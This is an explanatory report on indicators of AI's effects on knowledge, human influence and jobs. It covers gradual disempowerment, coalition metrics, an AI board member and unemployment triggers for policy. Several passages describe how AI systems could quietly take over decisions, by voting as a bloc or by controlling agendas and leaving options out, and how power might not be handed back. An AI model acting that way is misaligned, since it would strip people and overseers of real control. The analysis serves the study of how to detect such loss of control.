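Marchal and colleagues focus on *epistemic AI agents*, systems that pursue knowledge on their own and change what other people and machines can find out. They describe an agent that collects opinions about the stock market from social media and mistakes a fictional story about a company's collapse for news. Other systems repeat its report, and soon many independent sources appear to confirm the collapse. Counting sources would then overstate their diversity, since they all trace back to one piece of fiction.

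Marchal and colleagues suggest testing agents in simulated societies before release. In one test, researchers would populate a social network with AI agents, have some of them try to erase evidence of a historical event, and see whether the others noticed and restored it. After release, researchers would follow users over several years and check whether shared sources of knowledge had suffered. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that lost skills may take years to show up, by which time the agents being studied will be out of date. Simulations are faster, but their results are only useful if simulated agents respond to a missing event as historians and newspaper readers would.

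The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has a more concrete plan for measuring the conditions in which people form beliefs. Wanless, Lai and Hicks (2025), in *Assessing National Information Ecosystems*, looked for measures that could provide baselines for information, as temperatures and water levels do for the climate. They reviewed 133 existing indices and consulted 33 researchers from 20 countries. They kept only factors that countries could measure repeatedly, as numbers, and compare across cultures. These fall into 16 subcategories under three headings:

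| Heading | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|
| People | Age, education and languages; literacy and numeracy |
| Technologies | Devices people own; services they use, including AI; internet outages |
| Outputs | Advertising spending; closures of news outlets; websites people visit; topics in the news; content that platforms remove |

A country can add AI to this framework without redesigning it by counting chatbots as another service. If a region lost its newspapers while its residents switched to chatbots for news, the data would show both changes.

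Nearly all the factors describe conditions or use. Only the skills tests under "people" measure outcomes, and few countries have taken part in the OECD's adult skills survey more than twice. Wanless and colleagues say that most of the data they found came from one-off studies, so many countries still have no baseline. They also leave open how much weight each factor should have and which conditions make an information ecosystem healthy.

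### Who decides what is true

None of Carnegie's factors measures whether people's beliefs are accurate. This is largely deliberate. Wanless and colleagues mostly avoid judging the content of what people read and write, because such judgements can be biased and are easily politicised, as disinformation researchers have found.

Official surveys of belief accuracy call for caution because they need an answer key, and whoever writes it decides which citizens count as misinformed. A government could mark its critics' views as errors and then use the poor results to justify censorship. Even an honest government can get the key wrong. In March 2020, American health officials were advising most people not to wear masks against COVID-19. A survey based on that advice would have marked people wrong for believing they should wear masks, which officials began recommending in April.

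Carnegie's solution is to count things that people can agree on without settling who is right, such as newspaper closures. This makes the indicators harder to manipulate, though governments still could because they hold some of the data. For example, the framework includes how often the authorities intercept communications, which Canada, France and the United States publish but India and Singapore do not. Another drawback is that a country where most people believed a dangerous falsehood could still look healthy if it had plenty of newspapers and fast internet.

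Marchal and colleagues are more willing to assess content, but they want no single body to control the standard. They accept that ideas of good evidence vary between cultures and that central moderation is contentious. They argue that people should at least agree on procedures, which should be transparent, accountable, decentralised and open to revision. The public, experts and communities would help to set the standards, so that AI developers couldn't impose them. This limit on developers matters because the researchers work for Google, whose search summaries already influence what a great many people believe. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", which are human-checked collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge maintained by groups of libraries, universities and cultural organisations.

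Under these principles, several independent institutions would write a survey's questions and publish the answer key and every respondent's anonymous answers. Anyone who disagreed with the key could then recalculate the results with a different one, or re-mark the March 2020 answers about masks in April. The survey could also include predictions, such as next year's inflation rate, which could be checked against the actual outcome. But many of the beliefs that people most worry about, such as those about vaccine safety or the fairness of an election, can't be tested this way, and some institution would still have to say which answer is right.

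## Measures of human influence over collective decisions

People can hold accurate beliefs and still have little say in what governments and companies do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose much of their present influence without any AI system seizing power. They use the title term for a process in which AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture until people can no longer steer any of them. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment of individual users in Claude conversations, whereas this kind would affect whole populations.

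### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions serve people fairly well. First, people control institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders an army to fire on protesters has to worry that the soldiers will refuse. If machines did the soldiers' work, the protesters would lose that protection even if every law stayed the same.

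The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or another resource. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens' work tend to be less accountable to them, and taxes on an economy run by AI could put many more governments in that position. Norway is an exception. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a review of the paper, singles out a similar argument about culture. Until now, societies have needed customs and ideas that keep people alive and able to work. If AI did the work, harmful customs could spread without making a society poorer.

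Losses of human influence in one area could also cause losses in another. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that powerful economic actors have long influenced governments. A company that had replaced most of its staff with AI could spend the savings lobbying for laws that made replacement easier. Each replacement might look sensible because the AI was cheaper or better, so there might never be an event that alarmed anyone.

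These scenarios require years of further progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crisis or a political backlash could stop the process while people still had the power to reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each area:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
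|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income; AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are |
| State | The complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; how far democratic processes still affect outcomes |

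Statistical agencies already publish labour's share of income, but few of the other indicators have an established series. Most of those others track how much AI does, which could rise even while people kept control. The effect of democratic processes on outcomes comes closest to measuring human influence directly, but it is the hardest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and how low human influence could fall before the loss became critical.

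### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, use social choice theory in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree, however everyone else votes. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

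Take a town committee of five people that decides by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a choice, so the number of minimal coalitions is the number of ways to pick three people from five:

(5 × 4 × 3) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways in which people could lose influence. Fewer people may take part (*human disenfranchisement*), AI systems may gain decision-making power (*AI enfranchisement*), or AI may influence which options reach the people who decide (*AI agenda control*). Applied to the town committee, these changes give:

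| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two leave | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Four people and one AI | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five people, with an AI preparing the options | 10 | 3 | 10 |

When AIs take over seats, the number and size of the minimal winning coalitions stay the same, and only their membership changes. Once AIs hold three of the five seats, they can decide every vote by themselves, and the two remaining people can't win one without an AI's support.

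Counting seats can also understate the AIs' power. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect take decisions that millions of different people used to take. Suppose the committee has three people and two AIs, and both AIs run on the same model and always vote together. They then need only one person's support. If the three people vote independently, as though tossing coins, the chance that the second and third both agree with the first is

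1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

In the other three-quarters of votes the people are split, and the AIs decide the result.

Agenda control leaves the committee's figures exactly as they were. Suppose the five people can fund a clinic, a library or a park, and they rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Two | Library | Park | Clinic |
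| One | Park | Clinic | Library |

Suppose a majority of a committee prefers a clinic to a library, a majority prefers the library to a park, and a majority prefers the park to the clinic. The committee votes between two options, then between the winner and the third. If it starts with the clinic and the library, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. As long as members vote for what they prefer each time, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so an AI that sets the order can get any of the three results without having a vote.

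An AI system that draws up a committee's list of options could leave one out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. Human officials have always had this power too, so to judge what AI had changed, the committee would need a record of how officials used to draw up the list.

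In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. One AI that made all the decisions would fit this description, but so would five people who had to agree unanimously, since only all five together could decide anything. Anyone monitoring how close an institution is to the end state therefore also has to check who is in the coalition.

### Minimum human participation

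Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the committee with three people and two AIs, a rule might require at least two people to support any decision. This would remove the three of the ten minimal coalitions in which one person and both AIs outvote the other two people. The rule would have no effect on an AI that prepared the options.

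They also want organisations and governments to track the human membership of decisive coalitions over many years, since no single change is likely to look catastrophic. They suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, could treat this membership as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

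### An AI on the board of a state fund

In *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that a neural network called SKAI had become a voting member of its board. The fund holds stakes in the country's oil, uranium, railway and telecommunications companies. By the end of 2025, the board consisted of SKAI and seven people, including the prime minister as chairman.

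If every member votes and a decision needs five votes, the board has 56 minimal coalitions, of which 21 consist only of people. SKAI belongs to the other 35, and each person also belongs to 35, so by this measure SKAI has the same power as the prime minister. In practice, the other directors are probably more willing to vote against a neural network than against the head of the government.

SKAI's vote can change a result only when exactly four of the seven human members vote in favour, leaving aside any casting vote for the chairman. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* reports 21 meetings and 79 matters considered in 2025, but not how each member voted. Only minutes that recorded every vote could show whether SKAI had ever changed a result.

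Those minutes might not show most of SKAI's influence. SKAI also analyses the fund's documents and the board's decisions since 2008 to help members make better-informed decisions. If all seven people followed its analysis, its advice might affect every result even though its vote never changed one. The system runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's companies. If the fund's managers wrote its instructions, its vote could give more power to the people the board is meant to supervise. SKAI may also have hardly any influence, and the news agency Fergana asked whether its appointment was a publicity stunt.

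Human participation could also be hard to track over time, as this board shows. SKAI joined on 26 September 2025, the day after one of the board's seven human members left, and no other person filled the vacancy until December. A later notice from the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), says that the board "consists of eight people". The total is eight only if SKAI is counted as a person, so a researcher who compiled a series from such notices would miss the change.

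A board made up mainly of people can also serve the public badly. The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna* reports that in November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, who was also a board member, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the country is now moving to overhaul the fund. The board may therefore change again.

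### What an approval shows

In most organisations, AI only makes recommendations, which a person approves or rejects. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

A count of approvals can't show whether human reviewers made any difference. Suppose an AI recommends which of 1,000 grant applications to fund, and staff override it 20 times. They may have examined every application and agreed with 980 of the recommendations, or they may have clicked "approve" without reading most of the applications.

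To find out, the office could hide the recommendation in a random sample of 200 further applications until staff had recorded their own decisions. If staff and AI disagreed on 30 of these, or 15%, the office would expect about 150 disagreements in the original 1,000:

150 − 20 = 130

Staff probably approved about 130 decisions that they would not have made themselves. The AI's reasons may have persuaded them, perhaps rightly, so the figure measures the AI's influence, not the harm it did. If staff and AI had disagreed on only 2% of the sample, the low override rate would simply reflect agreement.

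The office would also need to keep the AI's original recommendation, any options it had discarded, the time staff spent on each case, and the final decision. Without the blind sample, it would still lack the most important information: what staff would have decided without AI. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) has the same problem. It proposes a system that is more likely to leave a decision to a person the more the person's choice would differ from the AI's. But nobody can observe the person's choice in advance, so the system has to rely on probabilities in borderline cases.

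### Delegating a task and losing authority

People can hand over a great deal of work and stay in charge. Ministers, for example, have long had civil servants draft their regulations. A minister who gives the drafting to AI keeps her authority if she can still set the aim, understand the draft, reject it and give the work to someone else. She loses it if nobody in the department can still judge the draft, or if rejecting it would bring the department to a halt. AI may write every draft in both cases, so the delegation shares that Anthropic calculates from chat logs couldn't distinguish them.

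The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a legal and political test for decisions that involve AI. They should remain under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest. An official's signature formally satisfies the first condition, but a citizen can contest a decision only if the official can explain it and has the power to change it.

Those who warn of disempowerment partly accept the objection. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with other AI systems. Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, for example by letting him build apps, but he worries that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could together leave no human really deciding anything.

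Moon and Boudreaux's most practical proposal is to test whether an organisation could go back to making its decisions without AI. A tax office could work without its AI for one week a year and record how many cases staff completed and how many mistakes they made. If the office failed the test, its managers would know that they no longer had a real choice about using the system.

People might also lose influence without being worse off. Aristocrats lost power relative to other groups during the industrial revolution, and few people now consider that a harm. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a smaller share of influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet even their basic needs. Their argument implies that the first could lead to the second if institutions stopped needing people altogether. The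 aristocrats' decline is limited evidence against this, because the economy and the state still depended on people.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

AI may also shift power between groups of people, for example from the public to technology companies. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index to track such changes among four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They treat power as a relation between two parties, and describe it along several dimensions:

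| Dimension | Meaning | A technology company's power over a university |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company can use | Money, computing power, advanced models |
| Means | How it uses them | Research grants, access to its models |
| Scope | Which of the university's actions it can affect | The subjects that researchers study |
| Degree | How much it changes the likelihood of each action | How much likelier a certain project becomes |
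| Costs | What influence costs the company, and what compliance costs the university | The grant; the research that the university gives up |

Suppose a university had a 20% chance of starting a project without the company's grant and a 70% chance with it. The degree of power is

70 − 20 = 50 percentage points

Here too, nobody can observe the baseline, because the university did receive the grant. Researchers would have to estimate the 20% from similar universities that didn't receive it.

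The index is a long way from producing numbers. A handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out ten steps for building such an index, and Kim and colleagues have taken the first, developing a theoretical framework. They recommend working out the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. The experts would have to agree on the groups, the indicators, the data sources and who should publish the results.

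Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power by late 2030 above 10%, even with practical safeguards. This measures what experts fear, but it doesn't show who holds power now or whether the balance is changing.

The most basic difficulty is that influence has no agreed unit. A billion dollars' worth of computing power and the authority to pass a law are both sources of power, but there is no common scale for comparing them. Kim and colleagues consider it futile to reduce an organisation's total power to a single number, and warn that even the separate dimensions may not be comparable. They would instead publish a profile of each group, scores for each pair of groups and a written report. They argue that imperfect indicators can still reveal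 the main trends. One example is the number of press releases an organisation issues, which is a rough sign of its attempts to influence the political agenda.

Moon and Boudreaux avoid the problem by counting coalitions, which works well when a group has a known decision rule. Their metrics would be much harder to apply to the price of bread or the popularity of a song, which depend on many separate choices rather than a vote.

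Even a finished power index could miss gradual disempowerment, because it covers only relations between human actors. If companies, universities and governments all handed their decisions to AI at the same pace, the balance of power between them might not change.

### Whether the warning would come in time

Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human control might be permanent. AI systems in charge would have to choose to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And removing AI from so many organisations at once would be costly and complicated. An indicator is therefore useful only if it changes before the loss becomes permanent.

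The coalition metrics could give early warning when AIs gain votes. As AIs take over seats on the town committee one at a time, the number of coalitions made up only of people falls from 10 to 4, then to 1 and then to 0. The largest drop comes with the first AI seat, when people still have four votes out of five. If an AI controls the agenda instead, the number stays at 10 however much influence the AI gains. Agenda control may be the more common route to influence, since most organisations use AI to prepare decisions and very few give it a vote. Blind samples and lists of discarded options would detect it better.

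Nobody knows how far human participation can fall before the loss becomes irreversible, so a minimum threshold for participation could be too low. Testing whether staff can still work without the system doesn't require this knowledge, as long as the tests begin while the organisation still employs people who remember how to do the work themselves.

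## Laws and proposals that would act automatically on an indicator

A *policy trigger* is a rule, set in advance, that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a stated level. This avoids the delay of choosing a response after a warning. California's tracker of unemployment claims has no policy attached, so if claims from occupations exposed to AI doubled, officials would still have to decide what to do. Anthropic and several American politicians have proposed triggers to deal with AI's effects on work, but none of their proposals has become law.

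### Five designs

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June that uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger". If unemployment is about 5% and workers are changing jobs quickly, Anthropic recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. At about 10%, it would support extending unemployment benefits, paying people who have exhausted them, and regulating how fast companies displace workers. For unemployment above "historical peaks", it discusses a universal basic income and a public fund with stakes in AI companies, but isn't ready to advocate specific policies.

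The framework gives no duration, so it is unclear whether one month at 10% would count. The top level is also ambiguous, because the highest monthly rate in the modern series was 14.8%, in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25%.

Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a bill planned by Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. Regulators, policymakers and federal grant and loan programmes would have to prioritise employment in their decisions. Kumaresan (2026), retelling the Axios report in *AI Tax Coming?*, adds that the quarters must be consecutive. The final text would need to settle this, because unemployment could exceed 5.5% in spring, fall below it in summer and exceed it again in autumn.

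The proposed *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would tax AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 6 August, and it went to two committees. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Casar's tax would apply from the start, and only its rate would depend on unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the initial rates as 2% of the value of the tokens a company's models process (tokens are the small units of data that models work with) or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever comes to more. If a company processed tokens worth $1 billion and had $800 million of such revenue, the two amounts would be

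Tokens: 2% × $1,000 million = $20 million

Revenue: 3% × $800 million = $24 million

It would owe $24 million. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, both rates rise when a measure called U-4 exceeds 5%. U-4 counts unemployed people plus discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. In a workforce of 1,000 with 48 unemployed people, the ordinary rate is 4.8%. If there are also three discouraged workers, U-4 is

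(48 + 3) / (1,000 + 3) ≈ 5.1%

The tax would therefore begin to rise slightly before ordinary unemployment reached 5%.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" triggered by indicators other than the unemployment rate. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three: sustained declines in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected sectors, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. He does not say how large any of these changes would have to be. A campaign memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) is less specific, promising payments "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The plan lost its main would-be sponsor in Congress when Bores was defeated in the Democratic primary in June, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher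 wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

The newest proposal, a draft law from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, would lengthen unemployment benefits during downturns and cover more workers, including gig workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Blake considers the draft unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Senate committee.

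| Proposal | Indicator and level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment at about 5%, at about 10% and above historical peaks | Training and wage insurance, then longer benefits, then possible new forms of redistribution |
| Schatz's plan | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal bodies must prioritise employment |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | U-4 above 5% | Higher tax on AI companies, and so more money for public jobs |
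| AI Dividend | Participation, pay, and productivity without job growth; no levels | Direct payments, training, oversight of AI |
| Wyden's draft | Unemployment at 8.5% | Up to 52 weeks of benefits |

These levels are well above recent unemployment, which was 4.2% in June 2026. In a workforce of roughly 170 million, another 2.2 million people would have to become unemployed to reach 5.5%, about 7.3 million to reach 8.5% and nearly 10 million to reach 10%.

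### Unemployment whatever its cause

Apart from the AI Dividend, all these triggers respond to unemployment whatever its cause. They don't require anyone to determine whether AI was responsible, which nobody can yet do well. GovAI's policy brief *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* expresses doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If benefits depended on such proof, laid-off workers might wait years while their former employers argued about the cause.

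How much the cause of unemployment matters depends on the response. A bookkeeper who loses her job has rent to pay whether her employer bought an AI system or went bankrupt in a banking crisis. But if a banking crisis pushed U-4 to 8%, the House bill would also raise the tax on AI companies, which had not caused it. Regulating the pace of automation, as Anthropic suggests at 10%, would do little for workers whose employers had run out of credit. Central banks also need to know the cause. Kumaresan quotes Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, who warned that ordinary monetary policy might not relieve AI-caused unemployment without adding to inflation.

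The question also returns in the details of two of the proposals. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, the House bill treats open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, by taxing the company that uses the model if its purpose is to reduce workforce costs. A tax inspector would have to determine why the company used the model. Wyden's draft includes extra support for people "displaced by AI disruption" while they retrain, so an official would have to decide whom AI had displaced.

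The greater weakness of an unemployment trigger is the harm it misses. An accountant who loses her job and accepts another at half the salary is employed. People who stop looking for work disappear from the rate altogether. If 50 people in a workforce of 1,000 are unemployed and 20 of them give up, the rate falls from 5% to

30 / 980 ≈ 3.1%

A drop in first jobs might barely move the unemployment rate. Even if all 3,800 young people missing a job in the invented workforce of one million kept looking, the rate would rise only from 4.2% to about 4.6%. That is below every level in the table except Anthropic's lowest, which describes an economy with normal headline numbers. *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reports that experts at a Senate hearing in July 2026 said AI's biggest effect might be to change the tasks people do at work. The unemployment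 rate might not register that kind of change at all.

Anthropic accepts that people may keep their jobs while their pay and job security erode. It recommends also tracking workforce participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them. Bores's triggers cover more of these indicators but also have baseline problems. The share of American adults working or looking for work fell from about 67% in 2000 to between 62% and 63% in the mid-2020s, largely because the population aged. A payment that began after any sustained decline could have started long before ChatGPT. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the effect of ageing, but would also leave out most of the young workers for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

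### Extended unemployment benefits

The United States has had an automatic trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. When a state's unemployment is high, the Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 or 20 weeks (Congressional Research Service, *Unemployment Insurance*, 2024).

The programme's basic trigger uses the *insured unemployment rate*, which is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a share of the jobs that the insurance covers. This rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. An insured rate of 5% indicates much worse unemployment than an ordinary rate of 5%. In 2024 the national insured rate was about 1.2%, while ordinary unemployment was about 4%. The insured rate also leaves out the people the programme is for, those who have used up their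 regular benefits. States can adopt an additional trigger based on total unemployment, but many have not, so equally depressed states may get different help.

The comparison with earlier years can end the extra benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's insured rate is 3% for two years, then jumps to 6% and stays there:

First year at 6%: 6 / 3 = 200% of the two-year average

Second year: 6 / 4.5 ≈ 133%

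Third year: 6 / 6 = 100%

In the third year the state no longer meets the test, although as many people are out of work as before. This moving-baseline problem, which can also hide a slow rise in deaths, would cost people their income here. Congress temporarily allowed a longer look-back in 2010 to keep the programme running. The law also makes a state wait 13 weeks after one period of extended benefits before it can begin another, a fault that Sen. Bennet's office (2025) wants to remove.

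Because the automatic programme was so limited, Congress repeatedly passed emergency extensions on top of it, and lawmakers had to agree on each one. After the 2007–09 recession, expanded benefits lapsed when unemployment was nearly 10%, according to Sen. Bennet's office (2024), which argues for making the system automatic.

Better triggers might not have improved on what Congress did. Economists simulated the weekly job histories of individual workers, grouped by state, and compared common proposals for automatic triggers with the actual extensions of unemployment benefits. Triggers designed to act at the start of a recession extended benefits in healthier labour markets than past practice had. The improvised extensions of 2001 and 2007–09 compared favourably with the automatic ones, and switching to automatic triggers would have added almost nothing to the cost.

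An early trigger is bound to act in a healthier labour market, because most job losses are still to come. Extending benefits that early also gains little, because someone laid off in the first week of a recession doesn't need a 27th week of benefits until six months later. An immediate trigger makes more sense for a cash payment meant to keep people spending. The simulation also compares triggers with what Congress did in two recessions when it eventually acted, so it can't show what would happen if Congress were deadlocked in the next one. The best argument for automatic extensions is therefore that workers could count on them, not that their timing would be better.

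### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger for sending money to households early in a recession. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. If the rate has risen by at least 0.5 percentage points, a recession has probably begun. Because the rule measures change, it works even when unemployment starts low, whereas a fixed level of 8.5% could miss the rise. In past data, the rule gave a signal early in every American recession from 1970 onwards, but this was not an independent test because Sahm already knew when those recessions had occurred.

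The rule then gave a false alarm. Unemployment was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3% in May, June and July 2024:

(4.0 + 4.1 + 4.3) / 3 ≈ 4.13%

4.13 − 3.60 = 0.53 points above the previous low

No recession followed. Part of the increase came from people entering the workforce and taking time to find jobs, rather than from layoffs. Sahm said at the time that the economy was not in recession. If the government had adopted Sahm's trigger, it would have sent the payments anyway.

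The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, from Sen. Bennet's office, contains a very similar trigger, which would apply to all states when the three-month average of national unemployment was at least 0.5 percentage points above its low. Wyden's 2026 draft builds on that bill. The false alarm of 2024 would have had a limited effect on a benefits programme like this, because only people still unemployed after exhausting their regular benefits would have received more.

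### The price of fewer false alarms

The Sahm rule uses one statistic. A government that wanted to catch harm to jobs, skills and knowledge would have to watch many, and each would add another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance that none gives one is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one is

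1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

In almost two years out of three, some indicator would cross its line although nothing unusual had happened. The government could wait until several indicators crossed:

| Indicators that must cross | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|
| At least one of 20 | 64% |
| At least two of 20 | 26% |
| At least three of 20 | 8% |

These figures assume that the indicators fluctuate independently, but real ones rarely do. If all 20 always moved together, they would behave like a single indicator, and the chance of a false alarm would be 5% no matter how many had to cross their thresholds. Requiring two indicators does little to prevent false alarms if both come from the same survey or both rise in any ordinary recession.

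It also makes real harm easier to miss. Suppose two indicators each have a 70% chance of detecting a real problem within a year, independently of each other. The chance that both detect it is

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

Alternatively, the government could keep all 20 indicators and move each line further from the baseline. Each indicator's chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about 0.26% to bring the overall chance down to 5%. On a bell curve, that moves the line from about 1.6 to 2.8 standard deviations above the baseline. A steadily growing harm that would have reached the old line after ten months would take about 17 to reach the new one.

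Requiring two quarters, as Schatz would, also adds protection but causes delay. Suppose unemployment stays at 4.2% until December and then rises by 0.3 points every month. The government publishes each month's rate early in the following month.

| Rule | When the rule is met | Latest published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Early April | 5.1% |
| Above 5.5% for one month | Early June | 5.7% |
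| Above 5.5% on average for one quarter | Early July | 6.0% |
| Above 5.5% on average for two quarters | Early October | 6.9% |
| At least 8.5% for one month | Early April of the next year | 8.7% |
| At least 10% for one month | Early September of the next year | 10.2% |

A rule that waits for two quarters instead of one month takes effect four months later, and about two million more people become unemployed in that time. In a sudden crisis like the pandemic, a two-quarter rule could respond far too late. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, but the rule would not have taken effect until early October, when the rate had dropped below 8%.

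A four-month delay may be reasonable for a slow change. Starting Schatz's response by mistake would also be disruptive, since every agency that makes grants or loans would have to change its priorities. The same delay is harder to justify for unemployment benefits, which cost little when few people qualify.

### Revisions, missing figures and who declares

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and a monthly change of less than about 0.2 points may be sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its seasonal adjustments each year. It later lowered the July 2024 rate from 4.3% to 4.2%, which put the increase that triggered the Sahm rule almost exactly at the 0.5-point threshold. A law has to specify whether the first published figure counts, because the government can't easily reclaim money from households after a revision.

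Sometimes a figure is never published. A government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting the household survey for October 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Any trigger that needed three consecutive months of data including October would have failed unless its rules allowed for a missing month.

An automatic trigger would also increase the political pressure on statisticians. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it sharply lowered its earlier estimates of job growth, and accused her without evidence of rigging them. No automatic trigger depended on those estimates, and many more people would have a reason to dispute an estimate if a small difference in it decided whether AI companies paid more tax.

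Triggers that look automatic can still leave room for discretion. According to PolicyRisk, the House bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the AI tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Unemployment would be most likely to surge in such an emergency, so the Treasury might be able to suspend the tax when the jobs programme most needed the money. For Extended Benefits, by contrast, the Labor Department regularly publishes a notice showing which states have met the tests, and nobody has to judge whether the economy is bad enough.

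### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. When something depends on a statistic, people have a reason to change the statistic itself, so it may no longer be a good guide.

An individual company could do little to manipulate the national unemployment rate. If one dismissed 10,000 people, the rate would rise by about 0.006 percentage points. A trigger based on layoffs that employers attribute to AI would be far easier to avoid, since a company could give another reason. An index of delegation would also be a poor choice, because the AI company that calculates it can change the result by redesigning its product or classifier.

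Governments have more influence over unemployment than companies do. Suppose 56 people in a workforce of 1,000 are unemployed, and two of them join a full-time training course and stop looking for work:

Before: 56 / 1,000 = 5.6%

After: 54 / 998 ≈ 5.4%

The unemployment rate is now below Schatz's threshold, although nobody has found a job. The training may be worthwhile, and officials may not have been thinking of the trigger when they offered it. Counting trainees alongside the unemployed would solve the problem.

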